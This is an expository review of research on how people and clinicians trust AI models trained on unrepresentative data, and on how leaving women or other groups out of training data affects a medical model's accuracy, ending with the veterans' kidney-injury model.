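Chen and Sundar's emotion-reader experiment shows that it can be reasonable for people to respond to results. Seeing four correct answers roughly halved the difference in trust between people who found the training data credible and people who did not. Four faces are too few to measure accuracy, but they can help to tell a good system from a useless one. A system that is right 90% of the time gets all four right about 66% of the time, while one that guesses between two emotions does so about 6% of the time. Four correct answers are therefore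 about ten times as likely if the system is good. Someone who at first thought the system was four times as likely to be useless as good should now think it is probably good.

This calculation assumes that nobody picked the four faces to make the system look good. A company demonstrating its own product might do that, and then four successes would show very little.

Another defensible reason to disregard a skewed training set is the belief that the missing group does not differ in any way that matters. A sample of men is good enough to study something that works the same way in everyone. This belief may be plausible for recognising a broken wrist on an X-ray, but it is much less plausible for interpreting a blood test whose normal range differs between the sexes. A good overall score can't confirm the belief if the test set included hardly any women.

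Sound reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. Many of the participants who looked at all-white training images saw no problem before they had any results to rely on. And when people in the emotion-reader experiment saw biased results, their trust fell but their desire to use the system in future did not, according to Penn State. Someone who was guided purely by results should have become less keen to use it. (They may have wanted to use it for fun, since reading faces in a prototype carries no risk.)

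### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies told participants who was in the test set, so we cannot know whether those who disregarded the training data were right to do so. An experiment that varied the make-up of the training and test sets independently would address this, but nobody appears to have published one.

Participants could read about a model planned for use in a hospital where half of the patients are women. The training set and the 1,000-patient test set would each be either 50% or 6% women, giving four combinations, all with a reported accuracy of 91%. Participants would then estimate how many of the hospital's next 100 patients the model will get right, and do the same for 100 men and for 100 women. The separate questions are needed because an overall estimate of 81 could mean 81 for both sexes or 92 for men and 70 for women.

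Participants who reason well should give the training set little weight after the balanced test, but after the skewed test they should expect the model to perform worse for women if the training set was also nearly all male. Additions to this design would help separate the other explanations.

| Explanation | Addition to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to sample bias | State plainly that the training and test patients were unlike the hospital's | Participants still expect the same accuracy for women |
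| Selection neglect | Remind some participants to think about who is missing | Estimates for women fall, mainly after the skewed test |
| Outcome bias | Give the accuracy for women and vary the overall score | A higher overall score still raises the estimate for women |
| Evaluability | Show some participants two models side by side | The training set matters more in the comparison |
| Size as quality | Keep the number of women at 42,000 and vary the total from 84,000 to 700,000 | Estimates for women rise with the total |
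| Machine neutrality | Replace the model with a doctor who learned from the same patients | Participants expect the doctor, but not the model, to do worse for women |

Researchers should also ask participants afterwards who was in each data set, to distinguish people who overlooked the information from those who considered it unimportant. Asking whether the information influenced their answers would be less useful. Four of Baron and Hershey's students said that they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. It would be better to have participants make a decision, such as whether to order a second test for a woman whom the model calls healthy, because people's estimates may not match what they do.

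The experiment would need about 2,000 people, 500 for each of the four combinations, before adding any of the variations in the table. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if estimates for women vary between participants with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a nearly all-male training set lowers them by five points more after the skewed test than after the balanced one. Researchers would also need a separate sample of doctors, who may know for which diseases the patient's sex matters.

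## Do clinicians judge such a model differently from the public?

Clinicians ask more precise questions about training data than most of the public, but there is little experimental evidence that they are better at rejecting wrong advice from a model that fails for some patients. Nobody appears to have run the most useful experiment, which would be to tell clinicians that a model's training data included few patients like the one in front of them and record whether they followed its advice.

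### What clinicians want to know

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most wanted to be able to compare the patient being treated with the people in the model's training data. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients with N1 cancer, which has spread to a few nearby lymph nodes, would still suit a patient at the more advanced stage N2. Another wanted to know which groups the developers had left out, such as pregnant women.

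Few of the people in the experiments with skewed sets of faces seem to have asked questions like these, but the clinicians had some help from their interviewers. They cared from the start about where the data came from, but their concern became more concrete once they saw a sample document with a breakdown of the training patients. The AI experts had raised that breakdown before seeing the document. The document's effect on the clinicians resembles that of the short reminder in Enke's number game, which made many people think about the data they couldn't see. A doctor on a ward usually gets no such reminder, and many of the clinicians said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read about a model.

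The eight clinicians, out of 26 invited, were also volunteers from academic or specialised hospitals and were probably more interested in AI than most clinicians. Mingels and colleagues chose the sample size in advance instead of interviewing until no new ideas came up, so the study can show what some clinicians care about but not how common those concerns are.

A second study asked clinicians about the VOCAL-Penn score, which many doctors already use to estimate the risk of death or worsening liver disease after surgery in people with cirrhosis. Its developers used records from Veterans Affairs, the US health system for former soldiers, which also supplied the data for the kidney-injury model. In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians for about half an hour each, after a demonstration of the calculator.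 Fifteen were liver specialists, and nine used the score regularly. Some worried about who was in the data. One said that "there's underrepresentation of women in the data" and that further validation with more information on women would help.

That clinician was right to ask for a test on women. Other clinicians said external validation in other health systems had made them more confident. Whether it should reassure them about a female patient depends on how many women it included. Patients seem to care less about this kind of evidence. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), a survey experiment about an AI device for heart care, found that whether the validation was internal or external was among the facts that mattered least to them.

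Despite the concern about women, the score has more than 15,000 users a year and appears in major medical guidelines. Its users may have good reason to rely on it. Khan and colleagues report that it predicts deaths after surgery better than three older scores, one of which tends to overestimate them. A surgeon with a female patient has to use something, and this score may still be the best one available even though its accuracy for women is uncertain.

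Like the public, clinicians take a large dataset as a sign of quality. A clinician in the Dutch study wanted to know how many patients the model was trained on to "estimate how good it is", and one in the VOCAL-Penn study said the large number of patients behind the score had persuaded many of the staff.

The clinicians in the Dutch study disagreed about what should happen when a patient falls outside the range of the training data. The AI experts suggested that the software could withhold its prediction or show a warning. Some clinicians preferred to decide for themselves, and one pointed out that some people in their sixties function like 80-year-olds. That is a fair argument about age, because a doctor can see how frail a patient is. It works less well for a model trained on men, because a doctor can't tell by examining a woman whether her blood tests have led the model to a wrong prediction.

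Clinicians also say they are more cautious when more is at stake. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 staff, mostly from the intensive care units and emergency departments of one US hospital group. For stable patients, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations, but only 44% said so for critically ill patients. The survey asked what staff would do and did not observe real decisions.

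### How much clinicians know about testing

Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, surveyed people working on five EU-funded projects. Of the 19 in the clinical group, about 80% said they did not know how to analyse a model's errors to find out when and why it goes wrong. Eight did not know how to check new data before giving them to a model, and seven never carried out external validation.

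With only 19 respondents, the true share who couldn't analyse errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 91%, even if they were a random sample of clinicians like them. They were already working on AI projects, so doctors in general probably know less. But the survey question was whether they could do the analysis themselves, which is harder than reading someone else's results. A doctor who can't code can still notice that a table has no row for women. Thirteen of the 19 also said that they evaluate and report biases in data sets, so they were aware of the problem even if they lacked some of the technical skills.

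Better evidence is scarce. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), most research on health professionals is about their acceptance of AI and willingness to use it. Researchers seldom test whether health professionals can interpret an external validation or check for differences between groups of patients.

In the survey by Chouvarda and colleagues, 16 of the 19 clinicians chose explainability as a reason to trust a model, and fewer chose transparency about the data and the model (11). They hoped to see why a model had reached its answer, but an experiment with real cases suggests that such explanations may not protect them.

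### Following a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's prediction. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive an explanation with each prediction, a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

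Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The results, as reported in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, were as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
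|---|---|
| No AI prediction | about 73% |
| Prediction from the standard model | 2.9 percentage points higher |
| The same with an explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Prediction from a biased model | 11.3 points lower |

The explanations did not prevent the loss, even when the heat map highlighted something irrelevant, such as the low bone density common in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Participants shown skewed sets of faces had to make similar inferences, and most of them also failed to see a problem.

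These figures can show how a biased model could harm a small group while appearing to help. Suppose the hospital's model affects clinicians like the standard model when the patient is a man and like the biased one when the patient is a woman. If 6% of patients are women, clinicians' overall accuracy rises by about 2 points (0.94 × 2.9 − 0.06 × 11.3), although their accuracy for women falls by 11.3 points. If half of the patients are women, overall accuracy falls by about 4 points. The model lowers overall accuracy once women make up more than about a fifth of patients. A hospital with a smaller share of women that measured only the overall effect would conclude that the model was a success.

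A model trained on data from too few women may do less damage than one that applies a fixed rule about them. But skewed records can produce such rules. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on such data could learn that being female lowers the risk.

The experiment can't show that clinicians ignore what they know about training data, because the researchers built in the bias and did not tell them about it as a fact about the data. The clinicians were like hospital staff who see a prediction without knowing that the training set was nearly all male. Their loss of accuracy shows that medical training and a picture of the model's reasoning were not enough for them to detect the fault. A plain sentence such as "this model learned from very few patients over 80" might have worked better.

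### Clinicians and lay people on the same task

Jabbour's team tested only clinicians, so their results don't show whether other people would have done worse. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts the same task. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, and for each one chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random.

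Some participants received no advice. Others received a recommendation from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Another group received the same biased output as a flag for risk of violence, without a recommendation. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means race or religion made no difference and 1.5 means the odds of calling the police were 50% higher.

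| Comparison and advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white man, no AI | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Black rather than white man, biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| Black rather than white man, biased flag | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Muslim man rather than one of unstated religion, no AI | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Muslim man rather than one of unstated religion, biased recommendation | 1.49 | 1.72 |
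| Muslim man rather than one of unstated religion, biased flag | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant differences, and they did so in both groups. Adam and colleagues conclude that clinical expertise did not significantly reduce the effect. About 100 people in each group saw those recommendations, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for clinicians. Most doctors also don't train to choose between an ambulance and the police, so the clinicians may not have had much relevant expertise.

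In one hint of a difference, clinicians followed flags from an unbiased version of the model but ignored those from the biased version, while non-experts did not clearly follow either. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model suggested calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians can notice when a model raises an implausible number of alarms. A model that misses disease in a few women would be harder to catch this way.

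Clinicians may also have trouble learning from their own patients that a model is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how patients responded. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless.

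| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share treated, effective drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Rated effectiveness (0 to 100), effective drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Share treated, useless drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Rated effectiveness (0 to 100), useless drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians believed the labels even though the outcomes contradicted them, as members of the public had done in the team's earlier experiments. This may be partly because the labels influenced whom the physicians treated, and therefore what evidence they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. But the physicians could have compared the treated patients, who recovered equally often under both labels.

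The physicians had to keep track of outcomes themselves, whereas participants in the speed-dating experiments saw a summary of the model's correct answers. Nobody had told the physicians whether the AI had been tested, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable for an unfamiliar disease. Even so, a doctor who expects to notice on the ward that a model fails for women would have a harder task than these physicians did, because the doctor would see fewer women and get slower feedback.

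Reviews of the wider research also find a gap between attitudes and actions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) compares specialists with less experienced clinicians. In four of five studies, specialists trusted AI less or found it less helpful. But in the ten studies of how clinicians used the AI's advice, expertise had mixed effects. Specialists may therefore follow a model about as often as less experienced clinicians do, even if they trust it less.

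### Telling clinicians about the training data

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether information about training data changes clinicians' judgement. They asked 420 US family doctors and internists to imagine treating a 33-year-old woman with the help of a fictional AI tool. Some read a five-sentence description of the tool, while others read a ten-sentence version that also covered where the developers had built and trained it, what data they had used, and its AUROC.

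The extra information had no significant effect on how confident the physicians were or on how much they thought the tool had improved their care. The largest difference, in physicians' confidence in their own decision, was 0.14 points on a five-point scale and was no longer significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The information also did not change whether they would use the tool in their practice or what they decided to do for the patient. In an earlier pilot study by the same team, a slightly longer description did make patients more comfortable with such a tool. Physicians may be harder to reassure with a few extra sentences, or may only skim them.

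The result is weak evidence of how physicians judge unrepresentative data, because the longer description did not mention a mismatch between the training patients and the woman in the scenario. It also included both the AUROC and a description of the data, so if the first raised confidence and the second lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out. Only about 4% of the 10,000 physicians in the original sample took part, for a $10 gift card, so the participants may not be typical.

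In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) taught clinicians about a model's weaknesses and then measured changes in their decisions. Twenty Dutch radiologists took a tutorial that used three scans to show what the model did well and where it tended to fail, including false alarms and missed lung nodules. Their understanding of the model improved. They then each assessed seven scans, before and after seeing the model's output, and changed their estimate of cancer risk in 32 of 140 assessments.

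Half of the radiologists had also answered questions to check their understanding during the tutorial, but this made no significant difference to how often they changed their minds. Since everyone took some form of tutorial, the experiment can't show whether learning about the weaknesses made them more selective. It also didn't vary what they knew about the training data, which differed from the scans they were reading. Part of the model was trained on data from a lung cancer screening trial, while the radiologists were reading heart scans on which nodules had been found by chance.

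Clinicians' stated concerns and their behaviour may differ partly because researchers have studied them at different moments. Clinicians interviewed about whether a model is fit for use will naturally ask about the training population, but when they see a prediction beside an X-ray, they are thinking about the patient's lungs. If that is right, their questions would be most useful before a hospital adopts a model, when there is still time to demand that it be tested on women.

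Researchers could test whether the same information also helps clinicians by making a small addition to Jabbour's design: telling half of them that the training set contained almost nobody over 80. If those clinicians relied less on the model for patients over 80 and as much as before for younger ones, they would be using the information well. They might instead distrust the model for everyone and lose the 2.9 points they had gained from the standard model.

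## Does leaving a group out of the training data make a model worse for that group?

It depends mainly on whether the same signs mean the same thing in the missing group. If they do, a model can work about as well for that group as for the people it was trained on. Otherwise it can do much worse, and no amount of data on other people will help. Researchers can't tell which is true from the share of women in a training set, so they have tested it by changing the mix of patients and retraining the model.

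### Three ways in which groups can differ

*Causality matters in medical imaging* points out that there is no limit to how badly a model could perform on new patients if nobody knows how they differ from the training data. Anyone who expects the model to work on those patients must therefore assume something about the kind of difference.

Groh distinguishes three kinds of change. A *population shift* (or covariate shift) is a change in the mix of patients, such as their ages. A *prevalence shift* is a change in how common the condition is, and a *concept shift* is a change in how the signs relate to the disease. Population and prevalence shifts can occur together. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University, where the patients were also younger.

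Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the risk of a disease using only men's data, and a hospital uses it on women too. The disease affects 10% of people under 60 and 30% of older people, regardless of sex. Of the men in the training set, 80% are under 60, but only 40% of the hospital's women are. The women's average risk is therefore 22%, compared with 14% for the men. A model that can estimate risk separately for each age group will learn 10% and 30% from the men, which are also correct for the women. A model too simple to use age would predict 14% for everyone and underestimate the women's average risk by more than a third.

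*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a general version of this. If a model can express the true relationship, the standard way of fitting it works essentially as well under a population shift as any method could. But the training set still has to include some older men, or the model will have no data on their risk.

A prevalence shift leaves the ranking of patients intact but makes the predicted risks wrong. The odds of malignancy were 36 to 42 at Duke and 27 to 76 at Emory. If malignant masses look the same at both, and benign ones do too, the risks from a model fitted at Duke's rate can be corrected for Emory by multiplying the predicted odds by about 0.41. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 29%.

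Concept shift is the hardest to deal with. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023), a study of liver cancer, Li, Lan and colleagues counted a liver enzyme as abnormal above 40 units in men but above 31 in women, so a reading of 35 is normal for a man but abnormal for a woman. Suppose that among people with readings between 31 and 40, 5% of the men and 25% of the women have some disease. A model trained only on men will give all of these women a risk of 5%, no matter how flexible it is or how many men are in its training data.

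Adding women to the training set helps only if the model's inputs indicate which patients are women. If 6% of the training patients with such readings are women and the inputs contain no information about sex, the model will predict the average risk, 0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 25%, or 6.2%. If the inputs do indicate sex, the model can learn the correct 25% for women, provided there are enough of them to estimate it.

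Leaving groups out of the training data did little apparent harm to two models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* describes a model trained on East Asian patients to predict leaking heart valves. It made accurate predictions for American patients and did equally well across ethnic groups, although ECGs are known to vary with ethnicity. In *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence*, a heart-failure model trained on White and Black Americans was about as accurate in a second cohort that also included Chinese American and Hispanic patients. The study compared whole cohorts, so it is weaker evidence about the two new groups than separate results would be.

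Average results for a racial group can be misleading. The heart-valve paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues as finding no significant differences between racial groups overall. *Advances in Electrocardiogram-Based Artificial Intelligence Reveal Multisystem Biomarkers* cites the same study as finding that a heart-failure model did significantly worse in younger Black patients. Both can be true, since good results for older Black patients can hide a problem in younger ones. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* describes a test on almost 100,000 patients in which a model that detects a weakly pumping heart had a high AUROC in all five racial and ethnic groups. Missing training data from a group may therefore matter for one prediction from an ECG and not for another.

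### How error falls with more examples

Most training sets contain a few members of the neglected group, so the practical question is how much more of them would help. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed an approximate formula for a model's error in a group:

error in group = σ² × (group's examples)^(−p) + τ² × (all examples)^(−q) + δ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
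| σ² | Size of the error that only examples from the group itself can reduce |
| τ² | Size of the error that examples from any group can reduce |
| p and q | How fast each of these falls as examples are added; at 0.5, four times as many examples halve it |
| δ | Error that remains however much data there is |

The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. In the enzyme example, the model needs data from women to learn what a reading of 35 means for them (the σ² term), but it could learn the effect of age from everyone's data (the τ² term). If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, σ is zero and only the total number of examples matters. The formula doesn't cover leaving a group out entirely, because it applies only above some minimum number of examples from each group.

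Suppose that for both sexes σ² is 2, τ² is 3, p and q are 0.5, and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 training patients, of whom 600 are women, the women's error is 2/√600 + 3/√10,000 + 0.05, or about 16.2%. The table compares this error with those for other training sets.

| Training set | Error for women | Error for men |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 patients, 6% women | 16.2% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 patients, 14% women | 13.3% | 10.2% |
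| 10,000 patients, 50% women | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 100,000 patients, 6% women | 8.5% | 6.6% |

Balancing the smaller set lowers the error for women by more than five points and raises the error for men by less than one point, because the set already had so many men that removing some makes little difference. But the error for women is even lower with the large, skewed set, because it contains more women and the extra men help too.

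Rolf and colleagues derive the training mix that minimizes average error across a population. Each group's share of the training set should be proportional to (its share of the population × σ²)^(1/(p+1)). For a hospital where 6% of patients are women, this gives 0.06^(2/3) = 0.153 for women and 0.94^(2/3) = 0.960 for men, so women should make up 0.153/(0.153 + 0.960), or about 14%, of the training set. So even a hospital that cared only about its average error should over-represent women. This would lower its average error only from 10.4% to 10.3%, but it would lower the error for women by almost three percentage points.

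Real data fit the formula only roughly. On images of skin lesions, Rolf and colleagues estimated that images of patients under 55 did almost nothing to reduce the model's error on older patients, while images of both groups reduced its error on younger patients. For older patients, p was about 0.2, so doubling the number of their images would reduce the model's error on them by only 13%. These estimates are unstable. When the researchers used 5,000 book reviews to plan a training set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% over ten trials.

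Adding data can even make a model worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. One training set of 16,965 skin images included 7,401 from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out of the training set raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### Experiments that change the mix

The best-known experiment on sex imbalance is in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020). They trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays, using training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. Every set had 48,568 images, with equal numbers of each disease for men and women, so neither the amount of data nor a prevalence shift could explain the results. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and confirmed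 the pattern with other types of network and a second collection of X-rays.

Models trained on one sex consistently did worse on the other. When one sex made up only 25% of the training set, average performance for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Models trained on a balanced set did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone. Replacing half of the men in an all-male training set with women therefore improved performance for women without detectably reducing it for men, as in the worked example.

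Li and colleagues did a similar experiment with medical records. They predicted which patients with fatty liver disease would develop liver cancer within ten years. To stop the model from relying on early signs of a cancer that doctors had not yet recorded, they removed the last months or years of each patient's history. With two years removed, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Training patients | Tested on men | Tested on women |
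|---|---|---|
| Men only | 0.914 | 0.834 |
| Women only | 0.873 | 0.927 |
| Both sexes | 0.931 | 0.960 |

The paper highlights a drop from 0.927 for a model trained and tested on women to 0.834 for a model trained on men and tested on women. This is a better test than comparing one model's results in men and women, because the drop can't be explained by women being harder to predict. The model trained on both sexes did best for each, but it was also trained on more patients, so its advantage may not come from the mix.

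The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 272 of the 220,838 patients the researchers started with developed liver cancer. When they removed four years of history, the AUROC in women was 0.806 for the model trained on men and 0.828 for the model trained on women, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

Training a model only on patients of one sex can make it more accurate for that sex than training it on everyone, if there is enough data. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* compared these options on two data sets. In both, models did worst on the sex left out of their training data. In the larger data set, training only on women raised accuracy for women from 85% to 91%. In the smaller one, single-sex training was no better than using everyone, probably because it left too few patients.

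Another apparent success for balancing is harder to interpret. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* describes models for patients with a bulge in the body's main artery, a condition more common in men. With equal numbers of men and women, the best model's AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.896 for women. It also rose for men, from 0.758 to 0.783, even though the balanced data included fewer of them. The researchers had balanced the sexes by choosing men whose aneurysms were about as wide as the women's, which may have changed the results for reasons unrelated to the number of women.

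### When balance does not close the gap

A model can improve for women as their share of the training set grows and still perform worse for them than for men. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) found several such gaps in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, using the same two X-ray collections as Larrazabal and colleagues. They used training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women, this time with only one image per patient so that people with dozens of X-rays would not dominate the data.

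The mix of men and women in the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases. But in the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, models were better at detecting a collapsed lung in men even when trained only on women, while in the CheXpert collection they were better at detecting it in women, whatever the mix.

One suggested explanation was anatomy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lower lungs, which makes X-rays harder for human radiologists to read too. In the formula, this would give women a larger δ, and adding more images of women could not reduce it. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. Anatomy also can't easily explain why the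 gap reversed between collections.

They then trained models on each collection and tested them on the other. For a collapsed lung, the large gap between men and women appeared only on the NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. The cause must therefore lie at least partly in the test data, for example in differences in image quality or wrong diagnoses in the records. Changing the training set would not fix either problem.

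Comparing groups of different sizes cannot replace such experiments. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chest X-ray model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were under-represented in the training data. But *FairLLaVA* (2026), which examined AI systems that write X-ray reports, found that the reports for Black patients were almost always the best, although the data included more than twice as many White patients as Black patients. Neither comparison changed the mix of patients in the training data, so the differences in performance may reflect how hard each group's images were to interpret.

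### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start with a *foundation model*, a large model that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images, and *fine-tune* it, or train it further for a particular task. A group missing from the fine-tuning data may have been present in the earlier collection.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A model that detects fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

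The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from more examples. Groups that had been rare in the earlier training data, or on which the model had initially performed badly, often gained nothing. The distance between groups in the model's internal representation was a better predictor. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers before classifying it. If images of sick men and sick women produce similar lists, and images of healthy men and healthy women do too, a rule learned from men should also work for women.

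Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this. Let ε be the distance between the two groups' distributions of lists among patients with the same diagnosis, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. If two classifiers use the same lists but were trained on different mixes, their accuracy in a group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and their overall accuracy differs by one percentage point, the limit is five points. The limit is loose when ε is large, but in the experiments the effect of the mix did tend to grow with the distance.

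In a simple test, a model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the digits were red or green. Leaving one colour out of the fine-tuning data made almost no difference, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd. But leaving out the low digits made the model much worse at classifying them.

In two foundation models for X-rays, balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race had little effect. Balancing it by X-ray angle or imaging procedure raised average accuracy in those groups by two to three points. These fine-tuning results don't show that a developer can safely leave women out of the training data from the start. When Alloula and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch, they found the same pattern but larger effects.

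Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, looked for racial differences in 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public foundation models. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model's AUROC differed by a statistically significant amount between racial groups. But in one hospital, 107 models had significantly different false-alarm rates between groups. In the median model, the racial group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 healthy X-rays than the group with the fewest. The models ranked patients within each group about equally well but gave some groups higher scores overall, so a single cut-off affected the groups differently. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed diagnoses.

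Balancing the data by race did not remove these differences when the researchers trained further models of their own. This was a weak test of balancing, because the balanced set had only about 28,000 images, compared with 180,300 in the full set, and the final classifiers still learned from unbalanced data. The study could also have missed modest differences in AUROC, because in the hospital with the 107 models, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant. That is nearly as large as the drop in the liver-cancer experiment. If the problem is the cut-off, a separate cut-off for each group might fix it without new training data, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this.

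A more accurate model won't necessarily have smaller gaps between groups either. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adapting one foundation model. The most elaborate had the highest AUROC for all eight findings, with pneumonia rising from 0.791 to 0.855, but it widened the gaps for some findings and narrowed them for others.

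The newest experiment suggests that the best mix can change with the amount of data. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets in Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on patients under 60, on older patients or on both, and tested them on all ages. With 100 X-rays of enlarged hearts, a model specialised in chest images did worse after training on both age groups than after training on either one. With 500, neither single-age set had a significant advantage. It would be premature to choose training patients on this basis, because the statistical analysis did not account for random variation between training runs, and another run might rank the sets differently.

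The recent work weakens the idea that a skewed mix of sexes or races always makes a model worse for the minority, at least for X-ray models that start from a large and varied collection. It is much less relevant to models that use blood tests and medical records, for which the liver-cancer experiment is closer evidence. A doctor considering such a model has good reason to worry if the training set had no women. The kidney-injury model for veterans is a less extreme case because its training set was so large that the 6% who were women may have been enough for the model to learn how the disease appears in women, though only its results for women can show whether it did.

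## What happened when a kidney-injury model trained on veterans was tested on women?

The model ranked women by their risk of severe kidney injury less accurately than it ranked men, both among veterans and at a university hospital. For kidney injury of any severity, the gap was small among veterans and absent at the university hospital. The model tested was a reconstruction of one that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The researchers who tested it doubted that the shortage of women in the training set explained the whole gap.

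### A two-day warning

Acute kidney injury is a rapid loss of kidney function that requires dialysis in the most severe cases. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) reports that it affects 10% to 20% of hospital patients and that over 10% of those affected die in hospital. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. Stage 1 starts when creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL or reaches 1.5 times the patient's usual level. Stage 2 starts at twice the usual level, and stage 3 at about three times.

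Creatinine rises late in kidney injury, when the damage is often hard to reverse, and automatic alerts at that point don't seem to change the course of the illness. Two days' notice could give doctors time to correct a patient's fluids or avoid drugs and scan dyes that strain the kidneys. Up to 30% of cases are preventable, according to *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness* (Suleyman and King, 2019), DeepMind's announcement of the model.

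*A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 703,782 VA patients. Its model, a recurrent neural network, processed each patient's measurements in order and updated its estimate every six hours of the chance of kidney injury within the next 48 hours. It had an AUROC of 0.921 and predicted 55.8% of the episodes that occurred in hospital. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* (Madami, Amaoge and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as a benchmark for later studies. Futurism was more critical because the model raised two false alarms for every correct one and nobody had yet tested it outside the VA.

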